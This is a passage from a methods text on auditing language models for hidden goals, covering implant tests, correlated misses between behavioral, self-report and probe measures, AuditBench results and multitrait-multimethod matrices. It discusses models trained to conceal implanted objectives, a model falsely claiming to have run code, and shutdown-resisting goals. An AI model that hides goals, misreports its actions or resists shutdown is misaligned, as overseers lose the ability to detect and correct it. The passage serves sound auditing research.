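Behavior detects the goal in 30 of the 40 copies that have it (75%) and gives false alarms in 8 of the 40 that don't (20%), so a high score multiplies the odds of a goal by 3.75. Self-report detects 24 (60%) and also gives 8 false alarms, so it multiplies the odds by 3. If the errors were independent, two high scores together would multiply the odds by 3.75 × 3, or about 11. In the table, however, both measures are high in 23 of the 40 copies with the goal and 6 of the 40 without it, which multiplies the odds by about 3.8, barely more than the 3.75 from behavior alone. If an engineer starts with a 10% probability that a model has the goal, two high scores would raise it to 56% under independence, but only to 30% using the observed counts.

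#### Counting joint misses

The misses show the same dependence. Behavior misses 25% of the implants and self-report misses 40%, so if the two were independent, we would expect both to miss 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%, or four of the 40 copies. Both miss nine. Nine or more joint misses would occur by chance about once in 3,000 such tests. Six or more would occur by chance 13% of the time, so 40 copies are enough to detect strong dependence but not mild dependence.

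To turn the count into a correlation, let *m₁* and *m₂* be the two miss rates and *j* the joint miss rate. Then

*r = (j − m₁m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))*

With *j* = 0.225, the error correlation is 0.125 ÷ 0.212, or about 0.59. By the effective-number formula, two measures with that correlation are equivalent to 2/1.59, or about 1.3, independent measures. This is approximate because the formula is designed for errors that are continuous and equal in size.

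The joint false alarms in the last column, where two measures agree on a goal that no one implanted, matter just as much. Copies without an implant have the same pretraining as the rest, so they also show whatever the model learned from stories about AI.

Two measures can both miss the objective without sharing a fault, because training may have failed to implant it in some of the nine copies. The engineers should therefore list each copy with its training route and verification result, and then read its transcripts.

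Pooling the routes can also make the measures' misses correlated. Suppose each measure misses 10% of the document-trained copies and 60% of the transcript-trained ones, and the misses are independent within each group. With equal numbers of each, both measures miss 18.5% of all copies, compared with about 12% if their misses were independent overall. The engineers should report both the pooled and the separate figures. When they audit a real model, they won't know how it acquired a goal, so the pooled figure fits that situation better.

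AuditBench reports success for each tool on each model, which can show where measures may fail together. One implant made a model give only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the tools that read or change activations helped. Both approaches probably missed the behavior because their prompts didn't mention Anthropic. The agent didn't think of claiming to be from Anthropic, and the tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts. When the model was allowed to write the user's side of the conversation, the affiliation came up, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

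Two other behaviors had misses that fell in different places.

| Successful runs out of 64 | Chat alone | Chat with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to mistaken users | 17 | 41 |
| Protects animal welfare | 60 | 37 |

If an engineer picked one of these two behaviors at random and ran both methods on it once, both would miss 14.5% of the time. If the misses were independent and the average miss rates were the same, both would miss 15.6% of the time. The two methods therefore complement each other slightly here, though Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviors to illustrate a contrast.

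The same test works for a probe. The engineers fit the probe on models outside the test, before they see the key, and record its results in the same table. They should then count the copies that all three measures miss. If their errors were independent, three measures with miss rates of 25%, 40% and 30% would all miss only 3% of implants, or about one copy in a set of 40.

### Goals that no one planned

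Engineers use these tests to decide how far to trust their measures on a model whose goals nobody chose. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small fraction of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behavior, and expect the model to learn the behavior more easily if it already tends toward it. They first confirmed this on their implanted models and on the seven AuditBench models that had passed their check, then tried the method on behaviors that nobody had planned.

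The next test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights of a small add-on brought out this behavior at 64% of the strength that training the whole add-on did. For two behaviors the model showed no sign of having, raging at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Gemma 3 27B, which is known to give distressed replies in long conversations, likewise learned to give them more easily than two comparable models did.

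This is encouraging for one method, but it was tested on behaviors, not goals. The criterion was also weaker. For Qwen, it was another team's search of many prompts, which found some that triggered the false claims about code and none that triggered the other two. Such a search can miss a rare behavior, and it is itself a behavioral measure. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false alarms or misses.

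The measures may also fail differently on unplanned goals than on implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues expect harmful behaviors that emerge in ordinary training to be more diffuse, and so harder to find, than ones instilled on purpose. The measures could share more error than they do in implant tests, because in ordinary development the same post-training could produce both a goal and the habit of denying it. In a model organism, the goal usually arrives after the training that taught the model how to talk about itself.

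The engineers learn more when a measure fails on an implanted objective than when it succeeds. If it misses an implant that researchers have verified, in a model that still behaves normally, there is little reason to expect it to find a fainter, unplanned goal. If it succeeds, the engineers should check which training methods it works for. Averaged over tools, the AuditBench agent found the implanted behavior in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models (trained on documents, with the milder concealment training) and in 22.2% on the hardest (trained on transcripts, with the stronger concealment training). No one knows which group a future model's goals will resemble. If agreement between the engineers' measures multiplies the odds by 8 on document-trained copies and by 2 on transcript-trained ones, they should report both numbers and use the 2 for decisions about the route-planning model.

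## Estimating shared variance across several goals and several methods

An implant test needs models whose goals someone chose. The engineers can also estimate shared error in ordinary models, whose true goals no one knows, by measuring several goals at once. If models that report one goal strongly also report two unrelated goals strongly, the goals can't explain the pattern, so the cause is probably how the engineers asked. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix organizes such comparisons, with goals here replacing personality traits.

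### Building and reading the matrix

Suppose the engineers test 50 models for three goals with no obvious connection: staying switched on (1), keeping fuel costs low (2) and keeping customers' addresses private (3). They measure each goal by behavior (B), self-report (R) and probe (P). Each model then has nine scores, which give 36 pairwise correlations across the models.

In this example, with invented numbers, three methods each measure three goals. Each score has a loading of 0.5 on its goal and 0.6 on its method, and nothing else links the scores. By the two-source formula, scores for the same goal from different methods correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and scores for different goals from the same method correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The diagonal holds each score's reliability, its correlation with a repeat of itself, which is 0.95 if the engineers average enough runs.

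| | B1 | B2 | B3 | R1 | R2 | R3 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 0.95 | | | | | | | | |
| **B2** | 0.36 | 0.95 | | | | | | | |
| **B3** | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.95 | | | | | | |
| **R1** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | | | | | |
| **R2** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 | | | | |
| **R3** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.95 | | | |
| **P1** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | | |
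| **P2** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 | |
| **P3** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading the matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest values. In the part of the matrix that compares two methods, the correlation for the same goal should exceed the others in its row, as 0.25 exceeds 0 here. It should also exceed the correlations between different goals measured by one method. The example fails this last criterion because 0.25 is lower than 0.36, so a score depends more on the method than on the goal.

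The measures are still useful because the methods' errors are uncorrelated with one another. The average of a model's three scores for one goal correlates with that goal at 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a single score.

### A source that reaches every score

Suppose that some models go along more readily than others with what a prompt seems to invite, and that this tendency has a loading of 0.5 on all nine scores. It then adds 0.25 to every correlation between them.

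| Cells | No shared source | One source in every score |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, different methods | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Different goals, same method | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Different goals, different methods | 0 | 0.25 |

Unrelated goals measured by different methods should not correlate, but the bottom row shows a correlation of 0.25. Subtracting this 0.25 from the other two rows gives the contributions of the goal and the method. Engineers who had studied only shutdown would see the 0.50 and might think the goal accounted for half of the variance.

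This source shows up in the matrix only because it affects all three goals. Stories about machines that resist shutdown, by contrast, might raise all three shutdown scores without changing the fuel and privacy scores. With a loading of 0.5, they would raise the shutdown correlations across methods from 0.25 to 0.50 and leave every other cell unchanged. Shutdown would then look like the best measured of the three goals. To find such a source, the engineers would have to vary the stories, as in the comparison of models trained on different portrayals of AI.

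### A probe that passes every comparison

The matrix can also make a redundant measure look excellent. Return to the example without a shared source, and suppose the engineers fit a separate probe for each goal to the behavioral scores. Each probe matches the behavior at 0.86, and its fitting errors are unrelated to everything else. The copying formula then gives these correlations:

| Scores | Correlation |
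|---|---|
| Probe and behavior, same goal | 0.86 |
| Probe for one goal, behavior for another | 0.31 |
| Behavior for two different goals | 0.36 |
| Probes for two different goals | 0.27 |
| Probe and self-report, same goal | 0.22 |

The correlation between probe and behavior is 0.86, which passes all of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, against 0.31, 0.36 and 0.27. But the probe correlates with the goal at only 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.50 for the behavior it copies. The comparisons detect a method effect that spreads across goals. A probe fitted separately for each goal copies behavior one goal at a time, which raises the same correlations that a real goal would raise.

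Factor analysis, which estimates unseen common causes from correlations, makes matters worse here. If one common factor lies behind the three shutdown scores, the square of behavior's loading on it is

*r(B,P) · r(B,R) / r(P,R)* = 0.86 × 0.25 / 0.215 = 1

Behavior would appear to measure the goal perfectly, because the factor is the behavioral score itself. A loading of 1 or more is a warning sign of this problem.

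The reliabilities sometimes reveal the copying. When two scores have separate random errors, their correlation should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If behavior had a reliability of only 0.61, the ceiling would be 0.78 even for a perfectly reliable probe, and a correlation of 0.86 would mean that the probe had learned chance features of the particular runs it was fitted to. Comparing the probe with behavior from new runs would remove this sign, but the probe would still depend on behavior. The engineers can rely only on their record of where the labels came from.

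### What researchers have counted as different methods

The value of a matrix depends on whether its methods can fail independently. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to language models. It measured the Big Five personality traits rather than goals, and its two methods were questionnaires, one with 300 statements and the other with 44. Both questionnaires used the same 1,250 combinations of 50 short biographies, 5 ways of introducing a statement and 5 ways of presenting the rating scale. Each statement had its own prompt, so an earlier answer could not affect a later one.

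In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Correlations between different traits were lower by 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o, and the researchers required a gap of at least 0.40. Models that had only been pretrained showed almost no agreement between the questionnaires, with average correlations from −0.01 to 0.05.

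One questionnaire could fail alone if its statements were badly written, but if a model was simply describing the character in the biography, both would almost certainly fail together, because they asked it to do that in nearly the same way. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the 0.90 correlation is closer to reliability than to validity. Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the personality scores with 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression, but those tests were also questionnaires, answered by the same models under the same prompts.

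*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) defines its methods as ways of changing a prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or giving the model a persona. The framework treats a model's answers as points in a space and splits an observed shift into a trait part, a method part and random error. To estimate the trait, it averages the points from several paraphrases. This removes the effect of a particular wording, but not an error that all the wordings share, such as a trained denial of any wish to keep running.

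The paper names a metric for each cell of its matrix but reports no data. One trait in the matrix is how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes, which Campbell and Fiske would have called method variance. Sakhawat and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the program that turns answers into points, so that program's errors could affect every cell.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied methods. Language models played public figures, fictional characters or anonymous chatbot users, and the researchers measured each of six personality facets with an 18-item questionnaire, 30 multiple-choice scenarios with fixed scores, and 18 open questions that another model graded. Campbell and Fiske's criteria held in 68%, 75% and 63% of tests on the paper's three datasets.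 If each test compared a single pair of correlations, random scores would pass about half the tests.

All three methods still depend on one description of the character. For the public figures and fictional characters, average agreement between a character's self-report and its behavior rose from 0.74, when the model had only raw dialogue, to 0.92, when the prompt listed the character's traits. The researchers are right that a response style that moved all six facets together could not produce the pattern in their matrix, but a prompt that sets each facet separately could. They accept that the matrix can't separate what is specific to a persona from the shared style of the model.

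Personality votes from an online community also provided an outside standard for these 75 characters. Self-reports correlated with the votes at 0.62, scenario choices at 0.57 and open answers at 0.52. The self-reports agreed more closely with the model's other answers, at 0.80 for scenario choices and 0.71 for open answers. Part of the gap may come from the shared prompt and model, and part from the votes, which covered only the five broad traits.

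Benchmarks provide the clearest evidence that method effects can be large in language models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 tests of capability and safety. They predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept, such as reasoning or refusal, and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model judge or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

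Desai and colleagues also found that scores for gender bias and racial bias on one benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender bias on two benchmarks, which fails the last Campbell-Fiske criterion. None of this concerns goals, and the researchers caution that low agreement among safety benchmarks may mean that a word like "bias" covers several things. Still, the engineers have reason to avoid using the same judge to score free-text self-reports and agent transcripts.

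### Correcting for shared variance afterwards

When the engineers can't redesign a study, they may try to remove the shared variance statistically. The most direct approach is a factor model with method factors. It applies the earlier loading formula to every score, but replaces the single shared source with a separate factor for each goal and each method. Software then searches for the values that best reproduce the observed correlation matrix. With three goals and three methods, it estimates 18 loadings, 3 correlations among the goals and 3 among the methods, or 24 unknowns in total. The 36 observed correlations appear to be more than enough to estimate them.

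But different explanations can produce identical correlations. The matrix with correlations of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.25 came from unrelated goals and a source of variance that affects every score. Two other explanations reproduce all 36 of its correlations.

| Account | Goal loading | Method loading | Additional link | Variance due to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source in every score | 0.50 | 0.60 | Shared source with loading 0.50 | 25% |
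| Related goals | 0.71 | 0.60 | Goals correlate at 0.50 | 50% |
| Related methods | 0.50 | 0.78 | Method factors correlate at 0.41 | 25% |

All three fit the data equally well, so the engineers need another reason to prefer one of them. The goals could plausibly be related, since a model that wants to stay switched on may also keep fuel costs low because it expects the firm to keep a cheap system. To rule this out, the engineers should choose goals with no such connection, ideally including one that almost no model could have.

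A factor may also represent something no one meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that standard factor models of scores from a public leaderboard produced one dominant factor, which appeared to represent model size. When Kearns included size in the factor model as a known quantity, that factor disappeared. The engineers' 50 models also differ in size, and larger models may be better at noticing a shutdown message and understanding the question about it, so a factor common to all the scores could reflect competence.

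#### Marker variables

A marker variable is a quantity that has no reason to be related to the goal but that the engineers measure in the same way. For example, they could ask a model how much it prefers streets whose names begin with M. If this rating correlates with the behavioral score for shutdown, the correlation estimates the shared error, and the engineers can adjust for it:

*adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)*

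where *r* is the correlation they want to correct and *m* is the marker's correlation. With *r* = 0.50 and *m* = 0.25, the adjusted value is 0.33. This is what behavior and self-report would correlate at in the example if the shared source were removed from both.

The adjustment is correct only if the source affects the marker as strongly as it affects the real measures. A question about street names may not prompt a model to play along. If the source's loading on the marker were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the marker would correlate with behavior at 0.10, and the adjusted correlation would be 0.44. If the source were a set of stories about shutdown, it would not affect the marker, so the marker's correlation with behavior would be zero and the adjustment would leave the original correlation unchanged.

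#### Partial correlation

Partial correlation, used earlier to control for an outside reader's ratings, can also control for a suspected source of shared variance, but only if the engineers thought to measure that source. Contreras's controls for length and formatting, for example, did not account for the link between self-reports and judges' ratings of responsiveness.

Controlling for a variable that is related to the goal can also remove real agreement. Suppose behavior and self-report correlate at 0.25 entirely because both measure the goal, and the strength of the goal correlates with model size at 0.8. Size then correlates at 0.4 with each measure. Controlling for size cuts the correlation between the measures from 0.25 to 0.11, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that most of the agreement came from size.

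Each correction therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested from the correlations, such as that the goals are unrelated, that the marker picks up the source at full strength, or that the control variable is unrelated to the goal. Separating the conversations, scenarios and label sources removes several kinds of error without anyone having to estimate their size. No correction helps the copied probe, because only fitting error remains once the engineers control for behavior. The probe's correlation with the goal is then (0.43 − 0.86 × 0.50) divided by a positive number, which is zero.

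### Correlations across models and within one model

A correlation across models shows whether models that score higher on one measure also score higher on another, while a correlation within one model shows whether the settings or prompts that raise one score also raise the other. The two correlations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example, where each model runs under two system prompts.

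| | Self-rated wish to keep running | Rate of altering the script |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, then 4 | 0.6, then 0.7 |
| Model B | 5, then 6 | 0.4, then 0.5 |
| Model C | 7, then 8 | 0.2, then 0.3 |

Within each model, the second prompt raises both scores, so the correlation is +1, but the correlation across the models' averages is −1. Pooling all six rows gives −0.83, which measures neither relationship well.

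Kocielnik and colleagues computed their correlations within models. As a check, they split each score into the model's average and the deviation from it, and estimated the relationship separately for each part. The average correlation in the shared conversation was 0.25, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.53.

When two scores rise and fall together as the random seed or temperature changes, those settings are moving both, so the correlation is weak evidence about a lasting goal. The correlation of 0.90 that Serapio-García and colleagues found has the same limit, because they computed it across prompts given to a single model. It shows that the model can play 50 different people consistently, but it is little evidence of what the model is like without an assigned biography.

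#### How many observations a study really has

Prompts that share a biography are not independent observations. The 1,250 prompts contain 50 biographies with 25 variations of each. If answers to prompts with the same biography correlate at 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the effective-number formula gives 25 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent observations per biography. The study would then have about 96 independent observations instead of 1,250. Serapio-García and colleagues cited the reuse of biographies as one reason for not relying on factor analysis.

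Contreras collected 258,097 answers from 25 models and, in the factor analysis, weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once. That left 25 observations for 240 questionnaire items, and standard measures of fit were poor. He relied instead on whether the same factors reappeared when he split or reduced the data.

So few models leave a correlation very uncertain. The usual interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* to

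*z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))*

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For *r* = 0.40 and 25 models, *z* is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.213. The 95% interval for *z* runs from about 0.006 to 0.841, which converts back to correlations from 0.01 to 0.69.

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 11 | −0.26 to 0.81 |
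| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 275 | 0.30 to 0.49 |

The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the models are independent. Contreras recomputed his 0.40 correlation for verbosity on thousands of random resamples of his 25 models and got an interval of −0.18 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

Models from one developer also tend to resemble one another, so 25 models from 17 developers provide less information than 25 independent models would. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor in his questionnaire had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original, on a scale where 0.95 or more means equivalent. Desai and colleagues accounted for this resemblance by resampling whole model families. The engineers should do the same, and report the number of developers next to the number of models.

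The engineers can average matrix cells of the same type, so they can learn more from a small sample than they could from a single correlation. In the example without a shared source, the average of the 18 cells that share neither goal nor method has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 independent models. A source that raised this average to 0.25 would be easy to detect. Comparing the influence of goals and methods is harder. The difference between averages of 0.25 and 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the estimates would be in the wrong order about one time in ten. The engineers would need roughly 200 models to tell the two averages apart with any confidence, and running more scenarios on the same 50 would barely help.
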